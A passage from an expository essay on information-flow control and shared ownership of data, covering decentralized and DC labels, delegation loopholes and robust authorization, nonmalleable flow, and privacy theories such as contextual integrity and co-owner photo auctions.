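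Stefan and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and say that policies with one owner and several readers, which are natural in the older model, require an additional device called clearance. The bank account in Myers and Liskov's example has a policy of this kind, because the bank may read the balance but only the customer may release it.

Clearance is an upper limit on the labels of the data that a program may read. *Flexible Dynamic Information Flow Control in the Presence of Exceptions* (Stefan, Russo and colleagues, 2012) illustrates it with software for reviewing conference papers. In this system, a program's label rises to the join of the labels of everything it has read, and the program can then write only to places with a label at least as strict. Clarice, a reviewer, has a conflict of interest with one paper. The label on her screen prevents her program from displaying the reviews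 of that paper, but the program could still read them and leak information through whether it finishes. If the program's clearance is below the label of those reviews, it cannot read them.

For the second regime, the couple would label the return A ∧ B and give both spouses' programs enough clearance to read it. Their screens would need a label at least as strict for the programs to display the return. Everyone else's programs would have a lower clearance. Neither spouse can publish the return alone, because neither has the privileges of both.

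But a clearance that lets Alice's programs read the joint return also lets them read everything that Bob has marked as his alone. The return is marked A ∧ B, so the clearance must imply A ∧ B, and any clearance that does so also implies B. The couple can avoid this by creating two extra principals, one for each of them, and using these only for the joint return. The formula notation then needs additional principals, just as the older model needed AliceBob.

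The device also moves some control away from the data. In the older model, the label lists the permitted readers. Clearance instead belongs to a program, so the owners depend on whoever starts the program to set it correctly.

The third regime is the easiest to express in both notations, because it results automatically when a program combines data from two owners. Stefan and colleagues use it to log in a user through software that does not trust the service checking the password. The login program L must keep what the user types secret from the service. The service holds the privileges of the user U and must withhold them from L until it has checked the password. The stored password hash, a scrambled version from which the password is hard to recover, has the secrecy formula U ∧ L. If the formula were only U, the service could keep testing guesses against the hash.

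The service compares the hash with what the user typed, and the result also carries U ∧ L. L cannot simply release it to the service, because a dishonest service could have compared the typed password with its own guess and would learn whether the guess was right. L therefore supplies a short routine that holds its privilege. The routine removes L from the result's secrecy formula and passes the result directly to a routine from the service, which checks that the result is genuine. The second routine returns U's privileges if the password was correct, and an empty set otherwise. Both parties have to consent to this exchange, but L's routine accepts the answer only if its secrecy formula is L, so only L learns whether the password was correct.

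### Later versions of the older model

The criticism about joint owners was already out of date for the Jif language when Stefan and colleagues made it. In 2008, Haav and Laud, in *Typing Computationally Secure Information Flow in Jif*, described a version of Jif with conjunctions and disjunctions of principals. Both Alice and Bob act for the disjunction of the two, which can therefore take the place of AliceBob in a policy:

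{Alice ∨ Bob: Alice ∨ Bob}

Nobody has to create a group or record its members. Bhardwaj and Prasad give the same definitions in their summary of the model.

This version of Jif also allows disjunctions of whole policies, which let someone read data if either policy permits it. A second way to label the joint return is therefore the disjunction of {Alice: Alice} and {Bob: Bob}. Alice can read the return under her own policy. She can also release it by changing her policy to admit everyone, because the disjunction then admits everyone too. Bob can do the same with his policy.

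Formula labels can incorporate the acts-for relation. Stefan and colleagues represent "p acts for q" as an extra axiom, p ⟹ q, which the system assumes whenever it checks a flow. Anyone who acts for Alice then satisfies [Alice ∨ Bob].

Myers has since used formulas himself, in *Flow-Limited Authorization* (2015), written with Arden and Liu. They built principals from conjunctions and disjunctions but found that these alone could express only limited policies. They did not consider such policies decentralized in the original sense, in which the owner keeps control over decisions to release information. They therefore added "owned principals". If the company Acme employs Bob, the principal Acme:Bob represents Bob, but Acme controls who may act for it. The owner comes first, so Acme:Bob differs from Bob:Acme. A confidentiality policy can then name an owner and a reader separately, much as in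 the older model.

*An Algebraic Approach to Asymmetric Delegation and Polymorphic Label Inference (Technical Report)* (Ren, Acay and Myers, 2025) uses labels that closely resemble DC labels. Each is a pair of principals, one for confidentiality and one for integrity, and the join is defined in the same way. The paper illustrates these labels with a cryptography problem in which two millionaires, Alice and Bob, want to find out who is richer without revealing their wealth. The result depends on both fortunes, so its confidentiality part is Alice ∧ Bob and its integrity part is Alice ∨ Bob. The program then declassifies the result twice, once for each of them.

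Ren and colleagues keep statements about who acts for whom in a separate list, which they call a delegation context. They regard the corresponding part of the decentralized label model as another way of writing the same thing. The two approaches have largely converged on joint ownership, and the more lasting difference is whether a label distinguishes readers from owners.

### Comparing label models

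Whether one notation can express something that another cannot depends on what counts as expressing it. Montagu, Pierce and Pollack (2013), in *A Theory of Information-Flow Labels*, set out to make such comparisons precise. They define a label algebra, which describes a set of labels and a notion of authority without the details of any particular system, and study several ways of embedding one label algebra in another.

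The simplest test is an injection, which maps each label in one model to a different label in the other. Montagu and colleagues find that this test lacks a clear computational motivation and rejects some reasonable translations. They replace it with a family of tests that account for what labels and authorities mean. One is based on what observers could learn about true-or-false values, and another on how programs behave in a small programming language that can use any label algebra. They apply this framework to simple models, such as lists of permitted readers, and to labels from existing programming languages and operating systems.

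Their result helps explain the disagreement over AliceBob. The decentralized label model of 2000 cannot express the joint return if a translation may use only the principals that already exist, but it can if the translation may add a group and only has to preserve who can read and release the data. The second standard seems more useful for choosing a system, since the couple presumably care more about who sees their return than about how many principals the system contains. The first standard still matters to whoever maintains the groups.

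Comparing labels also leaves out some aspects of security. Arden and colleagues object that label algebras are too abstract to express whether an attacker influenced a decision to release data.

### Who chooses the regime

Bob chose the label [Bob ∨ Alice] without needing Alice's agreement, even though the tax return also contains her income. If he had named only himself, she could not have read it. If the couple later separate, this label would let either of them give the return to a newspaper. Requiring both to consent would prevent that, but it would also let either of them block a mortgage application that depends on the return.

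The rules do constrain later changes to a label. If each spouse had entered their own income under their own name, the return would carry Alice ∧ Bob once Preparer had released it. Changing this to Alice ∨ Bob requires both spouses' privileges. Any program can change Alice ∨ Bob to Alice ∧ Bob without privileges, because the new label is stricter, but this affects only the copy it relabels. The system protects both spouses if both supplied data, but if one of them entered all the figures, the other has only the protection that the first label provides.

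The decentralized label model has the same gap, because whoever first labels an item decides which owners appear in its policies. Both notations can enforce a regime once someone has chosen it, but neither determines who is entitled to choose it. Co-owners who disagree need a way to settle the matter outside the labels.

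## Owners must also control delegation and influence

A label's effect depends on facts outside the label. The policy {Acme: Emp} lets a company's employees read its trade secrets, but the acts-for relation determines who counts as an employee, and Acme is not the only principal that can add to that relation. Similarly, an owner may authorize a release while someone else chooses what the program releases or when. Since the mid-2000s, Myers and various collaborators have argued that owning a policy means little if others can change its meaning or influence what is released under it.

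### A reader who delegates

Arden and colleagues begin with an insider attack. Acme's trade secrets carry the label {Acme: Emp}, where Emp is the group of Acme's employees. Bob works for Acme, so he acts for Emp (Bob ≽ Emp). A competitor, Rival, entices him to disclose the secrets. Bob adds the relation Rival ≽ Bob instead of copying them, which requires only his own authority. Because acting-for is transitive, Rival now acts for Emp.

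Any program may then change {Acme: Emp} to {Acme: Rival}. The owner is the same, and everyone who acts for Rival also acts for Emp, so the new policy seems to admit no new readers. Acme's system will now disclose the secrets to Acme's competitor, as if a program had used Acme's authority to declassify them, although none did. Arden and colleagues call this the delegation loophole.

Acme can't close the loophole by listing its employees by name, because anyone who acts for a listed reader may read the data too. No label can stop Bob from memorising a secret and repeating it over the telephone, but delegation does more damage because it lets Rival read everything that employees may read, including documents that Bob has never seen and documents that Acme has yet to write. Delegation also lets Rival read and release Bob's own data, but that may not deter a bribed employee.

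Myers's proof that the relabeling rule is safe does not rule this out, because it compares the old and new labels under the same acts-for relations. Once Bob has delegated, the old label admits Rival too. The proof does not address who should be able to change the acts-for relations. This gap became a practical problem in later systems such as SIF, a framework for web applications, and Fabric, a platform for distributed computing, which both use decentralized labels and let principals change their delegations while programs run. Several operating systems that control information flow with capabilities, which are transferable tokens of authority, have the same weakness because one process can pass its capabilities to another.

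### Copies that survive revocation

Acme's client list also carries the label {Acme: Emp}. While Bob still works there, he copies the list into a file labeled {Acme: Bob}. The relabeling rule permits this because Bob acts for Emp, which makes the new label stricter. Acme later fires Bob, and Emp revokes its delegation to him. He loses access to the original list, but he can still read the copy because its label names him directly. Arden and colleagues call this a poaching attack and knew of no earlier work that addressed it.

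Every step in the attack obeys the rules, and Bob is a legitimate reader when he makes the copy. Myers and Liskov had assumed that principals rarely revoke acts-for relations, and poaching shows that security depends heavily on that assumption. Distance makes revocation harder still, because notice of it may reach some machines late, and until then they will approve flows under a relation that no longer exists.

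Both attacks depend on a relabeling that the original model lets any program perform. Arden and colleagues conclude that a relabeling justified by who acts for whom is a kind of downgrading, and that systems should control it as such. To close the delegation loophole, a system must allow relabelings to rest only on delegations that the affected policy's owner trusts. To prevent poaching, it must also require that the owner trust the decision to relabel.

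Checking who acts for whom can also leak information. In *First-Order Logic for Flow-Limited Authorization*, Hirsch, Azevedo de Amorim and colleagues (2020) give the example of a social network on which Bob shows his photos, and his list of friends, only to his friends. If Alice asks for a photo and the site refuses, she learns that she is not on the list. Similarly, if a program asks a remote machine about a delegation only when some secret is true, whoever runs that machine learns the secret just by receiving the question.

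### Delegations as labeled data

To fix this, Arden and colleagues propose the Flow-Limited Authorization Model (FLAM), which applies the rules of information flow to delegation itself. FLAM splits each principal p into p→, which has only p's authority to read, and p←, which has only p's authority to write. The two together are equivalent to p. Someone who receives p→ can read p's data but cannot act for p in other ways. This is one of the finer grants that Myers and Liskov had wanted.

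These restricted principals also serve as labels, so data labeled p→ is data that requires p's authority to read. Principals and labels form a single set, and the acts-for relation determines which flows are safe. Information may flow from p to q, written p ⊑ q, if

q→ ≽ p→ and p← ≽ q←.

In other words, p trusts q to protect its secrets, and q trusts information that comes from p.

The set also contains owned principals such as Acme:Bob, which represents Bob under Acme's control. One owned principal acts for another if the same relation holds between their owners and between the principals they represent:

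p:q ≽ r:s if p ≽ r and q ≽ s.

Bob's grant to Rival can therefore support the relation Acme:Rival ≽ Acme:Bob, but not Rival ≽ Acme:Bob, because Rival does not act for Acme. Acme can still reject the first relation. It can also add delegations from Acme:Bob that Bob never made, although it does not act for Bob. If the employee group delegates to Acme:Bob instead of Bob, he can no longer add others to the group by delegating to them.

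The label Acme:Emp→ is the counterpart of the older policy {Acme: Emp}.

Each delegation carries a label of its own, which specifies who may learn of it and who vouches for it. The system records Bob's grant as

(Rival ≽ Bob, Bob←).

The label Bob← means that the grant is public and that only Bob vouches for it. Each machine in a network keeps its own set of delegations, and a dishonest machine can store a record that it acts for everybody. The model limits what anyone can prove with such a record.

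A machine checks whether p acts for q by searching for a proof built from stored delegations. Two labels restrict the search. The derivation label sets the minimum integrity and maximum secrecy of the delegations the proof may use. The query label tracks what influenced the decision to ask and how secret that decision is, much as the program-counter label does in Jif. A machine may pass the query only to machines that are allowed to learn what the query reveals.

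An ordinary proof of this kind is enough for an access decision, such as whether Bob may open a file. Relabeling data from q to p requires a stronger proof, which Arden and colleagues call robust. It depends on the integrity needed to speak for q, which for Alice's secrets is Alice←. When the relation depends on stored delegations, a robust proof that p ≽ q has to meet three conditions:

- Every delegation in the proof has enough integrity to speak for q.
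- Anyone who can speak for p's confidentiality can also speak for q's.
- Everything that influenced the query has enough integrity to speak for q.

### Where the attacks fail

In the reworked Acme example, the client list has the label Acme:Emp→, and the system holds two relevant delegations. The first, Bob ≽ Acme:Emp→, gives Bob read-only access and has the integrity of Acme:Emp. The second, Bob's grant to Rival, has only Bob's integrity.

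Moving the list to Rival→ requires a proof that connects Rival to Bob and Bob to Acme:Emp→. The connection from Bob to Acme:Emp→ holds because the employee group, Acme:Emp, vouches for it. The connection from Rival to Bob fails because only Bob vouches for it, and he can't speak for Acme:Emp. The search may not use that connection and finds no other route, so the system refuses the relabeling.

When Bob tries to copy the list to a file labeled Bob→, the proof needs only the delegation that the employee group vouches for. But Bob influenced the query, which lowers the integrity of the query's label below what is needed to speak for Acme:Emp. Having a trusted program at Acme make the request would not help Bob, because he controls where data labeled Bob→ may go next and has no authority to speak for the confidentiality of Acme's policy.

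Bob can still read the list while he works at Acme. The system will not make a copy governed by Bob's label instead of Acme's, so he loses access to the list when the employee group revokes its delegation.

Arden and colleagues prove a general guarantee of this kind, which they call robust authorization. Attackers may create any delegations they like and may run some of the machines that help answer a query, but they can't influence the answer beyond the authority they already have. They also can't learn about queries or delegations that are secret from them. Coq, a program that verifies mathematical proofs, has checked the result.

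*A Calculus for Flow-Limited Authorization* (Arden, Gollamudi and colleagues, 2021) builds these ideas into a small programming language. Any program can create a value that represents "Bob acts for Alice", but it can use that value to justify a new flow only in a context with Alice's integrity. A function that releases Alice's secrets to Bob therefore passes the language's checks only if it is restricted to such contexts. Otherwise Bob could call it himself and obtain every secret she has. The language leaves out owned principals for simplicity.

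### Safe from every principal's viewpoint

Even when the acts-for relations are correct and the owner has authorized a release, an attacker may influence which data the program releases. *Decentralized Robustness* (Chong and Myers, 2006) gives the example of an auctioneer who sells ten items in turn by sealed bids. The program keeps Alice's and Bob's bids secret, then declassifies both and computes the winner. If Bob could make the program declassify Alice's bid before he submitted his own, he could win every time with the lowest winning bid. If he could change the variable that holds her bid, the program might publish her credit card number or her bid for the next item.

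Earlier research had defined robustness against a single attacker. Let s and s′ be two system states that may differ in their secrets, and let a and a′ be two attacks. The system is robust if, whenever s and s′ look the same to the attacker after attack a, they also look the same after attack a′. The attacker then gains nothing by interfering, because every attack reveals as much as any other. The full definition makes an exception for attacks that reveal less because they stop the program from finishing.

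That definition needs one known attacker, but in the auction Alice and Bob worry about each other, and both may worry about the auctioneer. They may also disagree about what the others can do. If Alice guarantees that only the auctioneer has influenced a value, the guarantee counts for her and for anyone she acts for, but Bob disregards it. Without a guarantee from someone who acts for him, he has to assume anybody could have tampered with the value.

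Chong and Myers therefore calculate an attacker's power separately from each principal's viewpoint. For every pair of principals p and q, they consider what p believes q can read and influence. A system is robust against all attackers if it is robust for every such pair. When a program declassifies data and p believes that the release lets q read something new, robustness requires that p also believe q could not have influenced the data or the decision to release it.

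A compiler cannot check this directly. To establish that q had no influence, it would need to know that q does not act for any of the permitted writers, and q might start doing so after the check. The compiler can instead check a condition that remains valid as the acts-for relation grows. For a release that changes label L1 to L2, with program-counter label pc, it requires

L1 ⊑ L2 ⊔ W(pc) and L1 ⊑ L2 ⊔ W(L1),

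where W turns an integrity guarantee into a confidentiality policy by treating its writers as readers. The effect is that anyone who could have influenced the release, and who can read the data afterwards, must have been able to read it already.

Alice's bid meets this condition. Everyone can read the bid after the release, but only the auctioneer could influence the bid's value or the timing of the release, and Alice had already allowed the auctioneer to read it. If Bob could influence the timing, the compiler would reject the program. Chong and Myers proved, for a small language, that this check enforces robustness against all attackers. They added it to Jif without extensive changes to the compiler.

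The check also restricts the owner, who could authorize any release of its own data in the original model. Under this rule, the compiler rejects even an authorized release if an attacker could have influenced it. An owner would rarely want to make such a release, but ordinary transactions are harder cases. Suppose a customer pays a fee and chooses one of two files to download. The customer's choice determines which file the program declassifies, so the transaction violates robustness.

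Programmers can get around this with endorsement, the integrity counterpart of declassification, in which a program explicitly accepts the customer's choice as trustworthy. This weakens the guarantee. Attackers can now control releases, but only through values that the program has endorsed, and they must not influence the decision to endorse. Even the auction needs an endorsement, because Alice influences her own bid and Bob has to accept it as a valid input.

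Cecchetti, Myers and Arden (2017), in *Nonmalleable Information Flow Control*, found that endorsement can also be exploited. In their version of the auction, releasing Alice's bid requires both bidders' consent. Bob can't read it, but he can run a program that adds 1 to it and submits the still-secret result as his bid. The auctioneer endorses both bids and opens them, and Bob wins by 1. Their remedy, transparent endorsement, lets a program endorse data only if the people who supplied it could have read it. Combined with robust declassification, this gives nonmalleable information flow, a name borrowed from encryption, where a scheme is malleable if someone can turn one encrypted message into a related one. The auction becomes safe if each bid carries only its bidder's label, because anything Bob computes from Alice's bid then keeps her restriction and can't pass as his own. However, data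 that an attacker may have influenced but could not read can never be declassified or endorsed under these rules.

### Trusting someone with secrets or with influence

People often trust someone in only one respect. Ren and colleagues developed a general theory of such partial trust, which they call asymmetric delegation. If Alice delegates her confidentiality to Bob, he may observe everything she can. If she delegates her integrity to him, she trusts that nobody has maliciously changed the information he accepts. Cryptographers often assume that the parties to a protocol will follow its rules but try to learn each other's secrets. Those parties trust each other for integrity but not for confidentiality. On a blockchain where all data is public, participants have no secrets to keep from one another, but they don't trust one another to follow the protocol.

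Stating this trust separately keeps the labels simple. In the millionaires' problem, the result's integrity, Alice ∨ Bob, is weaker than its confidentiality, Alice ∧ Bob, so a check for nonmalleable flow would normally refuse to release it. If one line of the program declares that Alice and Bob trust each other for integrity, the two names become interchangeable in that half of the label:

Alice ∨ Bob = Alice ∨ Alice = Alice = Alice ∧ Alice = Alice ∧ Bob

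The result then passes. Without such declarations, the programmer has to write the mutual trust into every label and edit every label when a third party joins.

Ren and colleagues define delegation by the attackers it excludes. They represent an attacker as the set of principals it controls. An attacker is consistent with the stated trust if, whenever p acts for q and the attacker controls p, it also controls q. With only Alice and Bob, and no trust between them, an attacker may control neither of them, Alice alone, Bob alone, or both. If Alice delegates to Bob, an attacker that controls Bob must also control Alice, which rules out controlling Bob alone. If Bob also delegates to Alice, an attacker must control both or neither.

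They prove that this holds in general. Let S(T) be the set of programs that are secure against every attacker consistent with a set of delegations T. If T′ contains all the delegations in T and possibly more, then

S(T) ⊆ S(T′).

Each added delegation can only reduce the number of attackers to guard against, and every program that was secure before remains secure.

The theorem offers limited reassurance because a delegation excludes certain attackers from the analysis without making anyone more honest. Bob's grant to Rival, for example, excludes every attacker that controls Rival but not Bob. Acme most needs to guard against those attackers, but with them excluded, a program that sends Acme's secrets to Rival counts as secure. This makes it more important to control who may add delegations. In this framework, delegations are declarations in the program's text, so Alice and Bob depend on the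 programmer to state their trust correctly.

Separating the two kinds of trust also allows for an attacker who can influence everyone's data but read nobody's. Against such an attacker, almost every label is both secret and untrusted, so nonmalleable flow would forbid every downgrade. Ren and colleagues avoid this problem by considering only attackers who can read whatever they can influence. They regard the excluded attacker, who is malicious but not curious, as unrealistic. Their view is plausible for an attacker who has taken over a computer, but less obviously so for one who can only submit data and never sees what happens to it.

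### The price of these repairs

The new rules block some harmless flows that the original model allowed. In Myers's hospital example, any program could relabel a patient's record for doctor B's screen by relying on two existing delegations. In Arden and colleagues' model, a program with no special authority can perform only relabelings that would be safe without any delegations. The program would need enough integrity to speak for the patient's policy in order to display the record. This is a loss because one purpose of the complete relabeling rule was to let untrusted programs perform such relabelings.

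According to "Decentralized labels", requiring robust proofs for every decision would rule out many valid arrangements of trust and many ordinary uses of access control. The model therefore uses one set of rules to decide who may read data and another to decide how to relabel it, and developers have to know which applies.

Answering a query also takes more work. A machine can stop searching as soon as it finds a proof, but it has to try every strategy before refusing a request. The prototype stores intermediate results to avoid repeating searches, but must do so carefully because a line of reasoning that fails at one point may succeed later. The prototype implements only some of the rules for robust proofs, though these were enough to build a full role-based access control system in which untrusted users can't discover who secretly holds a role.

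Hirsch and colleagues criticise merging principals with labels, because a policy that protects Alice's confidentiality and Bob's integrity then becomes a principal, though it corresponds to no person or machine. They also point out that robust authorization is an unusual guarantee, hard to compare with noninterference. Their own logic keeps principals and labels separate, lets principals disagree about whom to trust, and has a noninterference theorem. But it has no built-in notion of ownership, the feature that the repairs were meant to strengthen. The criticism of merged principals seems right as a matter of clarity, although it does not affect the proof that the Acme attacks fail.

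No one system combines all of these protections. FLAM has owned principals and handles changing delegations, but does not restrict the endorsement of secret data. The language of Cecchetti and colleagues restricts endorsement but has no special support for delegations that change while a program runs. Ren and colleagues handle partial trust and nonmalleable flow together, but only for delegations that are fixed in advance. These guarantees apply only within a single programming language or label system. *Full Provenance on the COSS Causal Axis* (2026) notes this limit in flow-limited authorization and proposes attaching authority to individual events, so that a receiving service can check it even when a chain of requests crosses organisations.

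Designers of systems for AI agents now face the same choices. *Agent-ZTA* (2026), a security model for agents that delegate tasks to one another, requires each request to identify the chain of delegations that supports it. A separate policy determines which chains count, whatever the agent asserts, and an agent can't silently combine unrelated chains to gain permissions. The reasoning is the same as for not accepting Bob's word about who may read Acme's secrets. *Conflux* (2026) is more cautious. Its running system refuses every request to delegate and relies on an explicit list of permissions instead. Its design does include delegations, which are single-use, revocable, set to expire, and limited to a particular operation and resource, and its developers verified this design on finite models.

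## Rules should follow relationships, not owners

The repairs to the decentralized label model all assume that information has an owner, and they make the owner's authority harder to bypass. But some information has no obvious owner. Suppose Maya tells her friend Leo over dinner that she has started treatment for depression. Leo says he went through the same thing ten years ago, and they compare doctors and drugs. Both remember the conversation afterwards, and neither can withdraw it from the other. Both have a claim on it because it concerns both their lives.

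If a phone had recorded the conversation, a system could label the recording {Maya: Maya, Leo; Leo: Maya, Leo}. Both could then play it, and neither could release it alone. But this label doesn't match how most people would judge Leo for sharing what was said. Maya might not mind if he mentioned her treatment to his own therapist, but she would mind if he mentioned it to her employer. If she collapsed in the street and a paramedic asked what drugs she was taking, Leo ought to answer at once. In all three cases the owners are the same and Maya hasn't consented, but who receives the information and why are different.

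### Norms of a context

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum (2004), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, built a theory of privacy on judgements of this kind. Contextual integrity ties privacy to the norms of social contexts, such as medicine, education or friendship. These norms govern what information people may appropriately gather in a context and where it may go from there. Nissenbaum drew on the political philosopher Michael Walzer, who argued that different social goods, such as money, medical care and public office, should each follow their own rules of distribution. Nissenbaum (2010), in *Privacy in Context*, argues that people care most that information flows appropriately. She rejects two common definitions of the right to privacy, as a right to control personal information and as a right to restrict access to it.

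*Operationalizing Contextual Integrity*, SoS-VO's summary of a research project led by Serge Egelman, lists the five parameters of a norm in this theory. Three are people: the sender, the recipient and the subject, whom the information is about. The other two are the type of information and the transmission principle, meaning the terms on which the information passes, such as "in confidence" or "as the law requires". When Maya tells Leo about her treatment, she is both sender and subject, and the transmission principle is confidentiality between friends. If Leo tells her employer, the subject and the type of information stay the same, but the sender, the recipient and the transmission principle change.

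Consent can be one of the terms, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient. The paramedic does not need it. And even if an employer had every job applicant sign a form releasing their medical history, a follower of Nissenbaum could still object that medical history has no place in hiring.

*The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, an article critical of the theory, describes it as perhaps the dominant theory of privacy among policy-oriented scholars in law and computer science. It also credits the theory with explaining how people can keep a privacy interest in something they have already told a trusted third party, which is Maya's situation.

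### What a norm can express

*Privacy and Contextual Integrity* (Barth, Datta and colleagues, 2006) translates part of the theory into logic. Radics's lecture slides, *Privacy in Context* (2009), outline the model. Agents hold roles in contexts, and each agent knows certain attributes of other agents. Messages add to that knowledge, and a trace records how it develops over time. Norms specify which traces are acceptable.

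A positive norm permits a flow if certain conditions hold, and a negative norm forbids a flow unless certain conditions hold. A message complies if at least one positive norm permits it and it satisfies every negative norm. Because the logic is temporal, the conditions can refer to the past or the future. In simplified notation, two negative norms for Leo might be:

tell(Leo, r, Maya's health) → earlier(Maya agrees to r)

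tell(Leo, r, Maya's health) → later(Leo informs Maya)

The first norm allows Leo to tell someone about Maya's health only if she has already agreed to that person being told. The second requires him to let her know afterwards.

An owner and a reader list can't express all of this. Suppose Leo writes up the conversation from memory. He can label his notes {Leo: Leo}, and Maya owns no policy in that label, so he can publish them without asking her. A norm about Maya's health would cover the notes because she is their subject, no matter who wrote them. Labels also can't express the obligation to inform her afterwards, because they can block a release until an owner consents but can't require anyone to do something later.

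Barth and colleagues found that their model could express many of the privacy rules in three US laws: HIPAA, which covers health records, COPPA, which covers children's data online, and GLBA, which covers financial data. Standard procedures for temporal logic can then determine, for example, whether an organisation's policy satisfies a legal standard, or what an action will oblige someone to do later.

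One advantage of labels, however, is that a system can pass restrictions from inputs to outputs automatically, without interpreting the data. A system that enforces norms must detect that a message is about Maya and about her health. If Leo writes that "our friend has finally seen someone", software might easily miss both.

### The confidant as co-owner

Friends work out rules between themselves, often badly, and rarely consult the norms of friendship before they talk. The communication scholar Sandra Petronio has studied how they do this. Her communication privacy management theory keeps the word "ownership" but gives it a different role. Petronio and Reierson explain in *Regulating the Privacy of Confidentiality* that people believe they own their private information and have a right to control it. When they confide in someone, that person becomes a co-owner, and the personal boundary around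 the information becomes shared. Ideally, the co-owners then negotiate how to manage the information.

They have to settle who else may be told and how much. Leo might, for example, tell his wife that Maya is having a hard time without mentioning the diagnosis. They also have to settle how far each of them may decide alone. People often disagree about this because they belong to several boundaries at once. In one of Petronio and Reierson's examples, a younger sister confides that she is pregnant, and the older sister believes that she should tell their parents. Even if the older sister means well, she may leave the younger one feeling betrayed.

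In the decentralized label model, a bank that may read a customer's balance has no say in who else may read it. Petronio and Reierson count even a bank as a co-owner, but with a limited stake, because the customer confides in it only to get a service. They see a friend as taking on broader responsibility for the information. Leo has a further claim because he confided something in return, and people who add their own private information to a shared boundary believe that they retain ownership rights over it.

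Such claims can conflict, as in a dispute that Petronio, Child and Hall describe in *Communication Privacy Management Theory*. Jamie asks why Quinn has told others about their conversation. Quinn replies that the information concerns Quinn's health too, and that Quinn may do as they like with it. Petronio, Child and Hall ask whether Quinn should have spoken without telling Jamie, even if Quinn had the right. A system of owners can record both claims, but it can't determine what Quinn owed Jamie.

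Some people become co-owners of information against their will. Bartenders and airline passengers hear confessions and may feel obliged to keep them secret. Other co-owners use secrecy to do harm. Petronio and Reierson describe families in which a child's abuser makes the abuse a forbidden topic, sometimes for years. If the abuser counts as a co-owner of what happened, requiring both to consent to disclosure protects the abuser and isolates the child. I think no argument against equal ownership is stronger, because the child's right to speak should not depend on who else took part.

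### When the rules break down

Asking a confidant to keep quiet seems to help less than people expect. In *You can't tell anyone but*, Venetis, Greene and colleagues (2012) first questioned 409 college students, who reported that they had respected such requests. In a second study, 167 people described telling someone about a health matter. They did not expect the listener to pass it on, especially if they had asked for secrecy. The researchers then asked both people in 257 pairs what they had expected and what had happened, and found that the requests had limited effect. This last result deserves the most weight because it does not depend on one person's account.

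Many people never state a rule. Steuber and McLaren surveyed 273 adults about a time when someone had violated their privacy. Fewer than half had given the confidant an explicit rule, yet most blamed the confidant. Even those who later shared similar information with the same person mostly left the rule unstated again. People who renegotiated after the breach were more likely to report forgiveness and an improved relationship, though this may be because it is easier to renegotiate with someone worth forgiving. *We Were Not Prepared to Tell People Yet*, which draws on open-ended questionnaires about breaches on Facebook, also attributes them to a lack of explicit rules. Since both studies collected accounts of breaches, they can't show how often unstated rules work well.

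Salerno and Slepian (2022), in *Morality, Punishment, and Revealing Other People's Secrets*, measured how often people reveal others' secrets. They gave 152 people a list of 20 kinds of secret, from theft to planning a surprise, and asked which ones someone had confided in them. Together, the participants had been told 1,843 such secrets and had revealed 475 (26%). In a similar study that included secrets learned in other ways, the figure was 30%. Some of these disclosures may have been harmless or even permitted, so these figures are not rates of betrayal.

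One motive for revealing secrets was punishment. In an experiment, participants imagined that a remorseful friend had asked them to keep a secret from the friend's spouse. When they considered the secret morally wrong, 34% said they would tell at least one person, compared with 14% when they did not. With real confided secrets, people were more likely to reveal those that outraged them, but no more likely overall to reveal those they judged more immoral, perhaps because they also felt a stronger duty to protect the person who had confided in them.

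Leo's discretion therefore depends partly on what he thinks of Maya's conduct, which no agreement between them can fix in advance.

### Several people in one photograph

Several people can also have a claim to a group photograph, but a website can control who sees its copy. Squicciarini, Shehab and Paci (2009), in *Collective Privacy Management in Social Networks*, noted that social networks let whoever posted a picture set its audience, whatever the other people in it wanted. They proposed making those people co-owners who would choose the audience together.

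They considered and rejected several simple methods. Blurring or cropping people out spoils the picture. If each co-owner sets the audience on their own page, a stranger whom Alice excludes can still see the photo on Bob's. Negotiating until everyone agrees might never end, particularly as users are rarely online together. Showing the photo only to viewers whom every co-owner accepts avoids negotiation, but doesn't account for how much each person cares. Majority voting, they argued, lets shrewd users manipulate the result.

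Their alternative is an auction based on the Clarke tax, a method from economics for making group decisions. Each co-owner privately states how much each possible setting is worth to them, in credits. The system adds up the values and picks the setting g* with the highest total. A co-owner i whose bid changed the result pays a tax equal to what this cost the others:

tax(i) = max V₋ᵢ(g) − V₋ᵢ(g*)

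Here V₋ᵢ(g) is the total value that everyone except i puts on setting g, and the maximum is over all the settings. Squicciarini and colleagues work through a case with three co-owners:

| | Co-owners only | Friends | Public | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| C | 0.5 | 4 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Total | 4.5 | 7 | 6 | |

"Friends" wins. Without A's bid, "public" would have won by 5.5 to 5, so A pays the difference of 0.5, even though "friends" is not A's first choice. B pays nothing because the result would have been the same without B's bid.

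The tax removes the incentive for any one person to lie. Suppose Maya values keeping a photo private at 20 credits and Leo values publishing it at 10. Maya wins and pays 10. If she understates her value as 11, she still pays 10, and if she bids less than 10, she loses even though privacy is worth more to her than the tax.

But people can avoid the tax by cooperating. Suppose Maya bids 20 for privacy while two friends each bid 50 for publication, although it is worth only 5 to each of them. Either friend's bid alone would have beaten Maya's, so neither changed the result and neither pays. Ulusoy and Yolum (2021) make this kind of objection, warning that a group can work together to override one user's privacy repeatedly. They also doubt that people on a real network would work out a bid for every post. In *PANO*, Ulusoy and Yolum (2018) had software agents bid for their users instead, and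 taxed the agents whose preferred setting won, which should make collusion more expensive.

Another difficulty is that users earn credits by posting pictures and sharing ownership, so someone who posts little because she values her privacy has fewer credits to defend it with. The person who posts a picture also decides which of the people in it become co-owners, although the system gives extra credits for sharing ownership. Squicciarini and colleagues built a working version for Facebook but measured only its speed. It settled auctions among up to 12 co-owners in no more than about three milliseconds. They did not test whether people can judge how many credits their privacy is worth, which they list as a significant weakness.

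The rules differ in who can stop a photo from being published and who can lose:

| Rule | Who can block publication | Who can be overridden |
|---|---|---|
| Any co-owner may publish | Nobody | Anyone who wants privacy |
| Unanimity | Any co-owner | Anyone who wants to publish |
| Majority | Half the group or more | Any minority |
| Auction | Anyone who outbids the rest | Anyone the others outbid, even a majority |

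Unanimity is the safest rule for people who fear exposure, but it lets one person silence everyone else. An auction can protect one person who cares a great deal against several who care little, which a majority vote cannot do. For Maya and Leo, a majority vote is the same as unanimity because there are only two of them. An auction would at least produce a decision, but it would let Leo buy the right to expose her.

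### The case for keeping owners

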